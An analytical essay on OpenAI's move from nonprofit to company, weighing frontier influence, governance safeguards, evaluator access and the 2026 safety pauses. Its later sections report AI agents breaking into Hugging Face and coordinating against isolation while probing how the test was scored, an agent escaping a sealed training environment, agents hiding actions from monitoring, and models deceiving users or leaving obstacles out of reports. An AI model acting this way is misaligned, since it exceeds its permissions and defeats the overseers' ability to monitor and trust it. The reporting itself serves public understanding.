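Manheim tells OpenAI's story in two ways. In the economic version, language models were too lucrative for a single nonprofit to keep to itself, whatever its leaders did. In the second, Altman lost the trust of his colleagues, drove many of them to rivals and wasted a lead that OpenAI could have used to invest in safety. Manheim thinks both versions are worth telling and doesn't choose between them.

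His claim that OpenAI was "effectively alone" in large language models through 2021 is too strong. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, though it didn't publish Gopher for another year. Naver in South Korea and AI21 Labs in Israel announced models of similar scale during 2021. With that many developers at work, OpenAI was unlikely to remain the only company with the technology for long.

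Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who worked on Gopher, gave Cottier the best evidence that DeepMind was already on this path. He said its staff began building larger language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 only added "an organizational push". But Irving had come from OpenAI, so what he learned there may have influenced even this effort.

Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90 percent interval of one to 18 months. He based this on past trends in training compute and on comments from a few researchers, one of whom thought the effect was about a year. The estimate covers only GPT-3, which a nonprofit OpenAI could probably still have paid for, so the bigger question is how much OpenAI's later commercial products changed.

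OpenAI's products seem to have changed a good deal. Cottier notes that public excitement about GPT-3 took off when outside programmers with early access to OpenAI's paid service began posting examples on Twitter. The paper alone had attracted much less attention. ChatGPT then had a far larger effect. Google had kept its chatbots from the public for about three years, but in February 2023 it announced Bard. Google said there was so much excitement that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

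Google co-founder Sergey Brin later said that the company had "for sure messed up" by underinvesting after the transformer paper, and that it had been "too scared" to release chatbots because they say "dumb things" (Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*). Altman has said that Google could have smashed OpenAI if it had taken its rival seriously in 2023 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper*, 2025). Both men were speaking with hindsight, but they agree that Google had the means and didn't make the work a priority.

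The public could also use chatbots before ChatGPT. Meta put one online in August 2022 and Character.AI followed in September, but neither started a boom. Starting one required someone to release a chatbot that was good enough, free and easy to use, and then pay for the computing when millions of people arrived. A nonprofit with $100 million a year could have released a small trial version, but it could hardly have served a large part of the world for free.

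### How much would have changed?

If Google or a new company would soon have done what OpenAI did, a nonprofit OpenAI would have lost its place at the frontier, and other developers would have released much the same models at about the same time. If no one else was ready, the surge of investment in AI would have started later for every developer. The frontier would then have moved more slowly, and a nonprofit OpenAI would have stayed near it for longer.

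On this evidence, the substitutes for OpenAI's models were probably months behind, and at most about a year and a half. The substitutes for ChatGPT were further away, because Google had the technology but was afraid to release it, and the companies that did release chatbots had less success. Google had come close to a release in May 2022, and its former employees were already competing with it, so it probably would not have waited many more years. A reasonable guess is that the boom would have come one or two years later, but no one has measured the delay. It might have been almost zero if Brockman and Sutskever had left in 2019 and started the company Musk had told them to start.

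## Does working at the frontier buy influence?

If other developers would soon have built much the same models, staying at the frontier mainly gave OpenAI a say in how people build, release and regulate AI. OpenAI's leaders have argued since 2017 that only a leading laboratory gets such a say.

### The relevance argument

In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed to have the best AI results each year. He wrote that with enough money it would have a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The following January Musk warned that, without drastic action, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance".

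OpenAI turned this idea into a principle in its April 2018 Charter. It wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective at addressing AGI's impact on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. It gave no reasons or examples to support this. OpenAI was still a pure nonprofit at the time, though Altman was already designing an investment with capped returns. OpenAI (2025) later quoted the clause to California's attorney general to defend its restructuring.

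In its December 2024 post, OpenAI argued that it also had an impact by influencing others. It took partial credit for products competing with ChatGPT, for open models and for new work on safety, and wrote that its pursuit of leadership could "inspire other organizations to advance the mission too". But OpenAI had worried in its Charter about a competitive race that left no time for safety precautions, and rival chatbots could equally be evidence of that race.

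Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) made a similar case in more detail. The company said it existed largely because it thought safety research had to use frontier systems. That required an organisation able to work with large models and willing to put safety first.

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Decisions by AI developers and governments will largely determine whether AGI benefits people.
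2. To have much influence on those decisions, a laboratory must work at the frontier.
3. Donors will not pay for a laboratory to stay at the frontier.
4. The good that a laboratory does with its influence outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the race.
5. Therefore, a laboratory that wants AGI to benefit people should take investors' money and stay at the frontier.

The third premise looks right for the years after about 2022. OpenAI did not defend the fourth in the Charter or the 2024 post, but the conclusion depends on it, because a laboratory could have great influence and still leave the world worse off. Anthropic has been more open about this, writing in 2023 that it had to avoid speeding up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave safety researchers working on outdated systems.

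The word "must" in the Charter makes the second premise very strong. Amodei (2026) makes a weaker claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks a company can pull its rivals toward safer practices more strongly if it leads, but can still do so to some extent if it doesn't. He admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". OpenAI itself now puts less stress on leadership. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits the Charter's "must" clause and says that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone, although the Charter is still on OpenAI's website.

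A laboratory's influence can include deciding how to build and release its own models, studying the most capable models, setting practices that rivals copy, gaining money for public purposes, and getting governments to listen. A laboratory needs to be at the frontier more for some of these than for others.

### Deciding how to release its own models

Only a lab that has a frontier model can decide how to release it, but that decision may not change much. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic then began to offer Claude to customers, once Claude was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use. Holding Claude back may have delayed the chatbot boom by a few months, but it couldn't stop another company from starting it.

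Governments can overrule a company too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Investors can also set limits. Under its 2019 deal with Microsoft, OpenAI couldn't open-source one of its models for a year.

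OpenAI developed its best-known release policy, "iterative deployment", from its experience with GPT-2, a model that donations had paid for. The policy is to release systems step by step so that society can adapt to each one. Altman traces it to the lab's nervousness about GPT-2 in 2019. He now thinks the worry was misplaced but calls the strategy one of the most important things OpenAI has figured out. As a pure nonprofit, OpenAI could probably have kept making such decisions about leading models until about 2022. After that, it would have been deciding how to release models weaker than others already on sale.

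### Studying the most capable models

Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on frontier models. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how methods that work today change as models grow. Finally, if future models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from large models.

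In a footnote, Anthropic added that using another company's model through an API, the paid connection that lets outside programs send it questions, wasn't enough. Researchers who want to retrain a model, or work out from its internal numbers how it reaches an answer, need the model itself. This was a good argument in March 2023, when the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were far behind. By October 2026 they were only months behind on some tasks. Outsiders can now retrain and examine models much more capable than any Anthropic had when it wrote the footnote. But dangers that arise with the newest models will still appear first inside a company.

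Companies can also let outsiders investigate their models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models but doesn't train any, investigated. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

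In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how Anthropic designs its models. METR can therefore learn more about the newest Claude than a nonprofit with a $100 million training budget could learn from its own models.

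Researchers need access to frontier models, and owning one makes that much easier. A nonprofit OpenAI might have had more trouble than METR in getting access to other companies' models, because it would still have been trying to build AGI and rivals don't usually show each other their unreleased work. But it might still have got some access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company was in early talks with Hugging Face, which had organised the training of the language model BLOOM.

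### Setting practices that rivals copy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would add specific safeguards as its models reached set levels of capability. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* also lists Microsoft among the developers with similar approaches.

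The timing suggests that the others followed Anthropic, but the British government had also asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The idea came partly from METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals, which had been developing a framework for such policies. Anthropic credited that work with inspiring its own policy. A nonprofit without any models could propose the practice, but only a company with frontier models could show that a developer could adopt it and still compete.

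Amodei calls this process a "Race to the Top" and says it works partly through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and he is describing his own company's success. If he's right, a laboratory that wants this kind of influence has to attract sought-after researchers, which isn't quite the same as having the best model. In 2016, when OpenAI ran on donations, it was already attracting such researchers from Google by letting them publish.

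The best recent test is the response to Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its staff. He wanted them to check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to, and to report incidents (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported his commitment on 12 September. The same day, Altman wrote that it was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Before the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large companies had signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

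OpenAI has so far done less than Altman promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and the safety organisation Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but the agreements don't provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic got a public promise from its main rival within a day and a weaker version of the practice within about nine weeks.

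OpenAI probably wouldn't have responded so quickly to a lab that was a year or more behind. But a strong model alone doesn't give a company this kind of influence. xAI had trained one of the largest models in the world by July 2025, yet its rivals don't appear to have copied any safety practice from it. A frontier lab can also prompt its rivals to rush, as Google did when it announced Bard soon after ChatGPT came out.

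### Do outsiders need the companies' permission?

METR studies the newest models and affects how companies behave without building any models itself. This looks like strong evidence against the relevance argument, although METR can do much of this work only while companies cooperate. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* notes that researchers and evaluators had worried about this dependence before the October announcement. A laboratory can influence an independent review without editing it, by controlling what outsiders may see and publish.

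Anthropic's arrangement with METR deals with part of the problem. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, though it can remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. But Anthropic works with outside evaluators at three levels, and so far only METR has reached the top one. Organisations at the middle level see less but can publish without approval. At the lowest level, groups such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

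Anthropic compared the scheme to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal authority and a bank can't remove them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. In his November essay, Amodei proposed writing embedded evaluators into American law, along with compulsory risk assessments and testing. In an earlier essay, he had called for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, patterned on the one that certifies aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. METR's influence now depends partly on the companies that let it in, but outside evaluators would depend on companies much less if Congress passed such a law.

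A donation-funded OpenAI would have depended less on frontier labs. It could have studied its own models, even if they were one to three years old, and published whatever it found. It would have needed the labs' permission only to study the newest systems.

### Gaining money for public purposes

OpenAI's clearest gain from going commercial is money. The OpenAI Foundation, its nonprofit parent, held a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2025, roughly 950 times the cash OpenAI had raised in donations. The Foundation can receive more shares if the business reaches a certain valuation. Taylor announced that the Foundation would first commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", meaning practical ways to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits. That sum would pay for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's research for about 40 years at its 2018 rate of spending.

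Donations would probably never have given the OpenAI Foundation anything close to the value of its stake in OpenAI. In practice, that required commercial success, which OpenAI owed to its frontier models. But frontier models weren't enough on their own, since Google DeepMind and xAI have them too and no charity holds a comparable stake in either. The Foundation has its stake because OpenAI's founders started with a charity and put it in control of the company in 2019, and because two state attorneys general pressed for changes to the 2025 reorganisation.

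Wealth on this scale can buy influence over AI, but OpenAI made most of the decisions that shaped its current models before the Foundation had a large sum to spend. Taylor also gave no timetable for the $25 billion. The Foundation could pay for more independent testing of AI systems, but Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially independent of the company they examine. A group that depended on grants from OpenAI's parent would hardly meet that condition when it examined OpenAI. Its stake in OpenAI also ties the Foundation's wealth to the company's growth, which may affect how the Foundation uses its control.

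### Being heard by governments

On 23 September 2026 Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI, an opportunity few people get and one they had because of the companies they run. Frontier companies also have something governments want to use. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. An outside critic cannot get that kind of daily contact. It earned Anthropic only limited goodwill, since the Commerce Department's order came the same month.

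Employees of these companies also have some credibility of their own. In July 2026 more than 1,300 of them called on the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, took up their letter in a long list of recommendations for Congress and the government. A letter from people who build the systems is harder to dismiss as ignorant, and a nonprofit with a hundred researchers could have supplied far fewer signatures.

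But people without a frontier lab get the same kinds of hearing. Fei-Fei Li briefed the Security Council in December 2024 and Yoshua Bengio in September 2025. At the 2023 summit, the British government announced that Bengio, then a university professor, would lead what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI's capabilities and risks. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD. The report relies mostly on published research, so Bengio didn't need a company's permission to write it, though much of what anyone knows about the newest models comes from their developers.

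Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make deep learning possible, has briefed members of the US Congress. He knew a leading company from the inside after ten years at Google, but he was famous for research he had mostly done at universities. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and leaving seems to have made him more useful to politicians.

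Bengio and Hinton are among the most cited scientists alive, and few nonprofits could expect the same attention. OpenAI might have come closer than most. Sutskever had been Hinton's student and worked with him on the image-recognition system that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. If OpenAI had still been a charity when it published GPT-3, officials would have had good reason to ask its researchers what was coming next.

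It is easier to get lawmakers to listen than to get a law passed. In 2024 Bengio and Hinton supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. He then sought advice from a group of experts led by Li and two others from outside the AI companies. The legislature drew on their report when it passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. Anthropic supported that bill and similar ones in New York and Illinois. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several states now require companies to describe their safety practices publicly. Both companies and academics contributed to these requirements, but it isn't possible to say which mattered more.

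The Charter's claim that advocacy alone would be insufficient may still be true if it means that advocates can't solve the whole problem, but it is too strong if it means that only frontier laboratories get heard. Working at the frontier helps a laboratory reach governments, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient to make them act.

### Brockman's "moral high ground"

In January 2018, three months before OpenAI published the Charter, Brockman described a different source of influence. OpenAI's "biggest tool", he told Musk, was the moral high ground, and to keep it OpenAI had to do four things:

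- It had to try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its duty was to humanity.
- It had to put more effort into safety, and make clear that it wouldn't risk destroying the world in a race to the finish.
- It had to give governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice". Brockman said OpenAI often heard that governments mistrusted recommendations from companies, and named one whose identity OpenAI concealed when it published the email.
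- It had to be seen as a source of public goods for researchers, and keep other developers "honest and open" by example.

He had held a version of this view from the start. In November 2015 he hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group" and thought this was the best way for it to become a leading research institution.

Brockman had reasons to tell Musk this. Musk was threatening to withdraw, and the previous autumn he had said he would keep funding OpenAI only if it stayed a nonprofit. Brockman's private notes from two months earlier show that he wanted a for-profit company. His remark about governments is also hearsay. He wanted OpenAI to have size as well as the moral high ground, since in the same email he proposed a massive data centre and a staff of 900.

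Still, his reasoning is sound, because people give less weight to advice from someone who would profit from it. Later events support him. Governments chose a professor to lead their safety report, and when Anthropic wanted outsiders to judge its models in 2026, it required them to hold no shares in the company. OpenAI's researchers would have met that condition in 2018, but most of its staff would fail it today.

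Commercializing puts this kind of influence at risk even if a company's advice stays the same. OpenAI's *Public policy* page now lists direct lobbying, political action committees and politically active nonprofits among the ways it pursues its policy goals. Officials still want to hear from OpenAI, perhaps more than ever, but they know it is a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. No one has measured how much trust it lost. If OpenAI had stayed a nonprofit one to three years behind the frontier, it would have had less to show officials, but it also wouldn't have been selling anything.

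## Can influence gained through commerce serve the founding mission?

A nonprofit OpenAI could have advised governments without having anything to sell them. Critics of its commercial turn think it lost more by giving up this position than it gained by leading the field. Some say that freedom from investors was part of the mission, so by definition no commercial success could fulfil it. Others argue that investors, employees with shares and paying customers come to steer how a lab uses its influence. A third argument is that a lab competing for position makes its rivals hurry, which worsens the dangers it wanted influence to reduce.

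### Was freedom from investors part of the mission?

OpenAI's founders wrote in their 2015 announcement that having no financial obligations would help them focus on helping people. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Critics read such statements as promises about both how OpenAI would work and what it hoped to achieve.

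Musk holds the strictest version. He told the jury, "It's not OK to steal a charity." But he has not always held it. *OpenAI Email Archives* shows that three weeks before the launch he thought it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company). In 2017 he negotiated for a majority of the shares in a for-profit OpenAI.

Not For Private Gain (April 2025), an open letter from a coalition of legal scholars, AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, took a narrower view. The coalition accepted the company OpenAI formed in 2019 because the nonprofit controlled it, which the coalition saw as a way to use market forces without letting them take over. It objected to OpenAI's plan to end that control, arguing that no amount of money could advance the mission more than control over one of the world's leading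 AI companies.

OpenAI replies that its structure was always a means to an end. Sutskever testified that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure" (ABC7 News). The company's lawyers argued that its mission hadn't changed and that a nonprofit board still ran the company (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

The founding documents mostly favour OpenAI on this point. The 2015 announcement presents freedom from financial obligations as a means of doing more good, and the Charter defines success by what AGI does for humanity. But the founders chose that freedom because they feared what the profit motive would do to AGI. Anyone who replaces it has to show that the incentives under the new arrangement guard against the same danger.

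Taken strictly, the argument from definition also has the odd implication that a charity that fell years behind and influenced nobody would have honored the 2015 announcement, while a company that made AGI safe with investors' money would have betrayed it. That may be a reasonable view of what OpenAI owed its donors, but it doesn't show whether the influence OpenAI gained through commerce did any good.

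### November 2023

Under the 2019 structure, investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board. They could still refuse to invest in the next round, employees could leave if their shares lost value, and customers could switch to a rival whose product came out sooner. Critics claim that these pressures can override a board's legal powers.

In April 2025 twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's case, arguing that nonprofit control was central to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used it to recruit them. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that the Charter had served as "a smokescreen". Their accounts are good evidence of what OpenAI told its recruits, but weaker evidence of whether its leaders ever meant it.

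The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to remove him, testified that they had "buckets of concerns" about him, including lies and resistance to oversight. Piedmont Exedra reported that she had joined in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist investors, but came to doubt whether the board was really overseeing the company. Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year and called the dismissal a "Hail Mary". Altman told the jury that there had been misunderstandings and that he hadn't tried to deceive the board.

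Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and many of them had been about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. Sutskever said he regretted his vote and supported Altman's return. McCauley and another independent director resigned.

Nadella denied demanding that the board take Altman back. He said Microsoft had asked the board for clarity, tried to stabilise OpenAI and prepared to hire Altman and his staff if necessary. One of Musk's lawyers, Marc Toberoff, called Nadella instrumental in the reinstatement and in choosing the new board. These accounts can both be true, because Microsoft's readiness to hire the whole staff could put pressure on the board without any demand.

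The board hadn't dismissed Altman over a commercial decision, so this wasn't simply a conflict between money and mission. Staff may have acted out of loyalty to him or anger at the board's poor explanation, as well as to protect their shares. Still, the episode showed that the directors could not enforce a decision they had the legal right to make. At a pure nonprofit, staff would have had no share sale to lose and Microsoft no investment to protect. Staff could still have threatened to leave for Google, but the board would have had a better chance of holding out.

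### The compute promised for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that Superalignment never got close to that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI broke up the team that month, after both leaders left.

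The promise should have become easier to keep, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total compute tripled each year, as Epoch AI estimates its spending did, the full 20 percent would have been about 7 percent of the total a year later. OpenAI also had too few chips to serve a sudden surge in ChatGPT users. That explains the shortage, but it also supports the critics, because paying customers were competing with safety researchers for the same machines.

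A donation-funded laboratory would have had to ration compute too. If OpenAI had spent $60 million a year on compute, a fifth would have been $12 million, and the people training the main model would have wanted that money. But the laboratory would not have needed any compute to serve customers.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until the company dissolved it in late 2024, told the jury that the mission would be hard to achieve without such work. She had watched OpenAI's focus shift from research toward products. When a lawyer asked about the need for massive computing power, she agreed that commercial products required it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The relevance argument depends on the mission needing it. She may be right about some safety research, but Superalignment's leaders evidently thought they needed a great deal of compute.

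### How the safeguards changed

Altman told Congress in May 2023 that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused on [its] long-term mission", and listed five safeguards. The table compares them with the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, using Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| Safeguard in May 2023 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit fully controls the company | It appoints the directors, can dismiss them and can block releases on safety grounds, but has no general control |
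| Directors must put the mission first | They must do so only in safety and security decisions |
| A cap limits investors' and employees' profits | There is no cap; the nonprofit has 26 percent of the shares and may receive more |
| Most directors are independent | Unchanged |
| Only the nonprofit may govern AGI | The nonprofit has no such right |

OpenAI meant its profit cap to keep most of the wealth from AGI out of private hands. Altman said in 2020 that OpenAI might capture "all future value in the universe", and that it was "for sure not okay for one group of investors" to have it. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later ones. But The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, doubling in less than four years. In May 2025 Altman said the capped structure had made sense when one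 developer seemed likely to dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies".

His explanation is only partly convincing. If competition was going to keep profits modest, the cap would rarely have applied and investors would have had little reason to object to it. They may have wanted ordinary shares they could sell on a stock exchange. But some probably also thought OpenAI might earn more than the cap allowed.

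How much the nonprofit gave up depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. The lowest total cap consistent with the testimony of OpenAI's witness is $250 billion. With that cap, and ignoring its small share of profits below it, the nonprofit would have received everything OpenAI paid out over its lifetime above $250 billion. Under the new rules, it gets 26% of all payouts. The two amounts are equal when lifetime payouts are about $340 billion. If payouts reached $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $260 billion under the new rules, compared with $750 billion under the old ones.

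The calculation makes the old rules look somewhat better than they were. Later investors and the planned yearly increases would have raised the total cap, and with a cap of $1 trillion the two arrangements are equal only at about $1.35 trillion. OpenAI might also have raised less money, and so earned less, if it had kept the cap. The Wall Street Journal reported that it stood to lose $20 billion of a $40 billion investment if it didn't restructure by the end of 2025, so half the money depended on changing the structure that was supposed to restrain investors.

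OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, would have removed almost all of these safeguards. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object to a revised version. Not For Private Gain called the revised version a substantial improvement on the original, though still "inherently contrary" to the mission. It described the nonprofit's power over safety decisions as the most important gain. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board.

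When OpenAI's new structure took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so the same people had to be loyal to the public in one role and weigh shareholders' interests in the other. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year. The rule that puts the mission first doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, which is one of the main ways a company uses its influence.

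The coalition also feared that the right to extra shares would tempt the nonprofit to favour speed when caution might be better. The nonprofit receives these shares only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That means growth of about 17 percent a year, which is high for a company already worth $500 billion but doesn't require recklessness. The incentive would be strongest if the price were just short of the target near the deadline.

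These safeguards survived because OpenAI was still legally a charity, which gave two elected officials power over it. That counts in favour of the 2019 decision to keep a nonprofit in control instead of starting an ordinary company. But OpenAI's leaders had proposed giving up the safeguards in 2024, which is a warning about incentives.

### What the governance experts told the jury

Musk's lawyers hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, at $1,500 an hour. He testified that OpenAI hadn't followed the normal practices of charities, but he assumed that Musk's side would prove its facts. He assumed, for example, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He also thought the nonprofit had given up significant value in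 Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return.

Microsoft's lawyer, Randall Jackson, pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more with a more responsible board.

John Coates, a professor at Harvard Law School, testified for OpenAI that Schizer was repeatedly wrong and had given some opinions without any quantitative analysis. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer and another of OpenAI's experts, found that 92 of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries. In most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has. He gave the example of a trust that runs a school for poor children in Pennsylvania and owns the much larger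 Hershey chocolate company. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that both men said they saw no problem with OpenAI's for-profit company, which had created value for the nonprofit. Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant, traced Musk's gifts and testified that OpenAI had spent all of them on its mission.

This was a good answer to the charge that insiders had made the charity poorer, but a much weaker one to the charge that money steers the company. The school needs Hershey's profits, and the kind of chocolate Hershey sells makes no difference to the pupils. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to influence the product itself, so a stake worth $200 billion can't make up for poor decisions about how the company builds AI. McCauley's and Campbell's testimony bears more directly on those decisions. However, both were unhappy with OpenAI's direction when they left,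 and the loss of trust and change of priorities they described are hard to trace to particular investors.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's defenders can point to three occasions in 2026 when it accepted a delay for safety. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

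On 20 September OpenAI found that an agent in training had got onto the internet from a supposedly sealed environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. During the pause, it set other agents to look for ways out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside world. OpenAI then cut off internet access altogether during frontier training.

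In late September, OpenAI also canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what a task allowed. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide.

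OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time, so the delay had done little to deter investors.

It isn't clear how much safer GPT-6.2 was than GPT-6.1, which OpenAI had held back partly because of how it reported its work to users. According to the company's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. That comparison is with the model already on sale, so GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on the one OpenAI dropped.

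To OpenAI's supporters, these events show a company putting safety before sales, with models powerful enough for the choice to matter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's new safety requirements slow its releases. Critics can reply that OpenAI was responding to accidents its own systems had caused while it was competing to build them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had also found ways OpenAI's agents could hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

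The pauses can't settle the argument about incentives, because OpenAI's mission and its commercial interests both favored them. A model that deceives customers or breaks into other companies is bad for business, so a purely commercial firm might also have held it back. It is also unclear whether the nonprofit used its new powers. OpenAI wrote that the Safety and Security Committee may oversee such decisions, but not whether the committee or the company's managers made this one.

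A better test would be whether OpenAI would withhold a profitable model that worked well for customers but endangered everyone else. It may soon face that choice. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some unreleased models were harder to control and might never reach the public. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Neither company has announced a general halt.

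### Does competing make the danger worse?

Mowshowitz directs the side-effect argument at Anthropic, but it applies equally to OpenAI. Amodei admits that his company is racing to build very powerful AI while trying to draw its rivals into safer practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that this leads others to compete on both capabilities and safety. If the safety practices that spread are inadequate, as he believes Anthropic's are, the company has sped up a dangerous technology without enough protection in return. He adds that, by Amodei's account, a developer can still promote good practices from second place, so it doesn't need to fight for the lead to have influence. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it has sometimes done so, but not always.

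Altman made OpenAI's usual defence before OpenAI existed. In his first email to Musk about the project, in May 2015, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway", he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. On this view, if OpenAI had stayed out, the race would have continued with one fewer careful competitor.

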